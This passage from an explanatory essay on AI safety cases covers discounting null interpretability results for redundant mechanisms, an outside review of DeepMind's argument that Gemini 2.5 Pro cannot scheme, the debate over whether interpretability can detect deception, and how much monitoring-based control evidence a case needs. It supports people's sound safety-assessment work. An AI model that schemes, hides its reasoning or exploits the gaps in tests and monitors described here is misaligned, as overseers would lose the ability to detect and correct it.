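| Weight after the discount | 2.4 to 1 if half of natural mechanisms are redundant, and between 1.5 and 5.9 to 1 if the share is anywhere from 90% to 10% |
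| Remaining doubt | A reader who began with a 10% suspicion should now have one of about 4.5%, not 1.2% |
| Repeat the experiment if | We retrain the model, change its tools or give it a different kind of work |

The company's answer confirms the defeater, because the method missed 70 of the 100 mechanisms with backups. The company could improve the experiment or limit its claim to these two directions and these 1,000 tasks, but the narrower claim would support the rest of the safety case much less.

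It could also accept the doubt, but Bloomfield and Rushby would then require it to show that the chance of being wrong, combined with the worst consequences, falls below a threshold for concern. A 4.5% suspicion might be tolerable if a person approves every large payment and the model can't delete the original records. The same suspicion about a model that runs safety research would be much more serious. Small doubts can also add up, so the final case can contain only negligible ones and minor ones whose combined risk is acceptable. Their rough guide is that ten minor doubts might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

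Assurance 2.0 normally leaves accepted, or residual, doubts out of its confidence calculation, on the assumption that they are insignificant. If the company listed its redundancy problem as a residual doubt and left the weight at 9.5 to 1, the calculation would not include the discount. The company therefore has to put the lower figure in the evidence entry itself, and reviewers should check that it has.

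Deleting evidence can have a similar effect. A simple way to calculate confidence in a case is to multiply the confidence in its parts, so removing a weak part raises the total. Seven parts at 99.3% each give a total of 95.2%, and six give 95.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this oddity and point out that removing a necessary part leaves a gap in the argument. They use the totals mainly to compare arguments. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes such methods of assessing confidence as "fairly weak".

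A real case may have dozens of defeaters. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much each could damage the argument and lower confidence in the top claim, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. By that standard, the accounting company should investigate redundancy before running another thousand prompts.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

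*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt by outside reviewers to apply the method to a real example. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. It then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

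Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Bloomfield co-wrote it, so it wasn't a neutral trial of Assurance 2.0. The team listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already identified. DeepMind had called its defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future, without estimating the risks they posed or explaining why those risks were acceptable. The reviewers therefore considered the case incomplete and didn't assess overall confidence in it.

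Several defeaters applied to the argument itself. A model without situational awareness could still be dangerous if, for example, its instructions or tools supplied the information it lacked. The reviewers also questioned whether harm requires stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, even though nobody had hidden anything. The incident is good evidence that ordinary controls can fail, but weaker evidence that a saboteur could rely on such failures.

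Other defeaters concerned the evidence. DeepMind had run 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. As with repeated ablations, more tests of the same kind added little evidence. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the tested behaviours, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

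DeepMind's team judged the evidence in words because they considered numerical estimates too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. Trying to estimate numbers made them examine the evidence more carefully, but they found the results "not directly useful". This is a reason for caution when calculating a discount. A ratio has some basis if the developer has counted how many planted mechanisms its method found. DeepMind's case had no such count, and without one, calling the evidence "weak" is more honest than giving it a ratio such as "2.4 to 1".

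The reviewers assessed the case as support for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was a research exercise, many of the gaps are less serious. The case also relied on behavioural tests, so the review shows how to record doubts but not how to assess an ablation or steering result.

### Questions for the developer

The review ends with a long list of information that developers should provide. Adapted to internal interventions, it comes down to these questions:

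1. Which decision does this result support, and would you decide differently without it?
2. Which version of the model did you test, and did it have the same tools and instructions that it will have in use?
3. What result would have counted as finding the mechanism, and when did you decide that?
4. How many planted mechanisms did the method find, how many of them had backups, and how many decoys did it wrongly flag?
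5. What happened when you patched in the other direction or suppressed several candidates together?
6. What did random directions do, and could the model still do its ordinary work during the intervention?
7. Which other methods did you try, including any you left out of the report?
8. How strong is the evidence before and after the discount?
9. Which doubts did you accept, and why are they tolerable?
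10. What would make you withdraw the claim?

The fourth question is the most revealing, because a developer without a count can't properly answer the eighth. If an answer involves security or trade secrets, the DeepMind reviewers recommend that the developer say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

### Whether interpretability should bear weight at all

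The DeepMind reviewers also criticised the company for not looking inside the model. A model that leaves a configuration file alone may not understand its situation, or it may understand and choose not to act. A behavioural test can't distinguish the two. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes deployment.

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that establishing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Engineers manage with far less testing because they understand the design well enough to be confident beforehand that it contains few or no critical faults. Nobody understands a large language model that well, and interpretability is attractive mainly because it might eventually provide that understanding.

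Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of interpretability's most prominent advocates. Developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error, and there are a huge number of possibilities. Amodei argues that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. Advocates similarly argue that looking inside a model could reveal deception, because a deceptive model can write whatever its overseers want to read but should have much more difficulty disguising the computation that produced the words.

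Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote several of the papers discussed earlier, used to find this persuasive. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. He objects that people who rightly distrust behavioural tests often fail to hold internal methods to the same standard. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for checking how much they have understood. Some of a model's behaviour may come from a long tail of messy special cases rather than a few clean mechanisms. To rule out deception, researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to explain, and even 99% might not be enough. A capable model might also learn to organise its computation in ways that defeat the tools.

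Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one method among several. Developers can use probes that take little compute to choose which outputs to inspect more closely. Steering can make a behavioural test more informative by changing whether the model represents the situation as a test. An internal finding can also give researchers a hypothesis to check in some other way. Even a method that misses a lot is worth adding if its errors don't coincide with those of the other methods.

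For absence claims, Nanda's argument is currently stronger. Steering lowered the investigator's success rate in AuditBench, and Anthropic relied on realism steering without knowing its sensitivity. Neither fact refutes Amodei, who is arguing about what better tools would make possible. Nanda's pessimism is also a forecast, and he acknowledges that large numbers of AI systems doing research could prove it wrong. His argument doesn't imply that null results are worthless, because he is most doubtful about highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and many safety cases don't require that much reliability.

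### How far a null result can move the decision

One researcher who doubts that companies will produce rigorous safety cases for very powerful AI has put numbers on the problem. Suppose a model's architecture, its behaviour and experiments on model organisms all look favourable, which the researcher considers only about 15% likely. The probability that the model is scheming might then be around 3%. If the safety case has to bring the risk of an existential catastrophe down to 0.25%, it still needs further evidence that favours safety by about 13 to 1. (Converting the two percentages to odds gives 12.3 to 1, and the example treats any uncontrolled scheming as catastrophic.)

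The illustrative null results fall short of this:

| Further evidence | Weight in favour of safety | Remaining probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Null result at face value | 9.5 to 1 | 0.32% |
| The same result after the discount | 2.4 to 1 | 1.3% |
| The same test repeated indefinitely | 2.7 to 1 | 1.1% |
| Methods A and C from the previous section | 6.9 to 1 | 0.44% |
| What the example requires | 13 to 1 | 0.24% |

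The null result isn't enough to meet a limit of 0.25%, even without the discount. The researcher also sees some merit in a limit of 1%, which the result would meet at face value but not after the discount.

Three discounted results would together reach about 13 to 1 if their errors were independent, but that would require methods that differ much more than three kinds of ablation do. The rest could also come from evidence that the developer can *control* the model, for instance by monitoring it closely enough to prevent harm even if it is scheming. That evidence would need a weight of only about 1.4 to 1 if the null result were taken at face value, but about 5.5 to 1 after the discount. A developer who skips the discount could therefore badly underestimate how much monitoring it needs. The researcher thinks there is about a 25% chance that even 4 to 1 is infeasible for very powerful systems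 without crippling costs.

### Checking that the decision-maker understands

An executive can sign off on "2.4 to 1" without knowing what it means. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) propose that reviewers also assess the decision-maker's understanding. They worry that companies under pressure to release models quickly, and increasingly using AI to write documents, can produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands.

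The proposal adds two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, sets out why the argument is coherent, what facts it depends on, whether it fits outside knowledge, and whether its simplifications are true enough for the decision. One such simplification is that removing a component reveals what it contributes. This may be true enough when researchers are looking for parts that affect refusal, but redundancy makes it a poor basis for an absence claim.

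In the second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. They support this by showing that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. For example, the head of the accounting company might have to predict what happens when researchers suppress one of two equally good ways of recognising a test. If they expect half the effect of suppressing both, they haven't understood the defeater.

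The team tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that working through the documents improved the safety argument and the design of the system. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so we don't know whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a rehearsed answer. Better understanding also wouldn't make the experiment more sensitive. An executive who understood the accounting company's entry perfectly would still have evidence of only 2.4 to 1, and might reasonably decide to give the model a smaller job.
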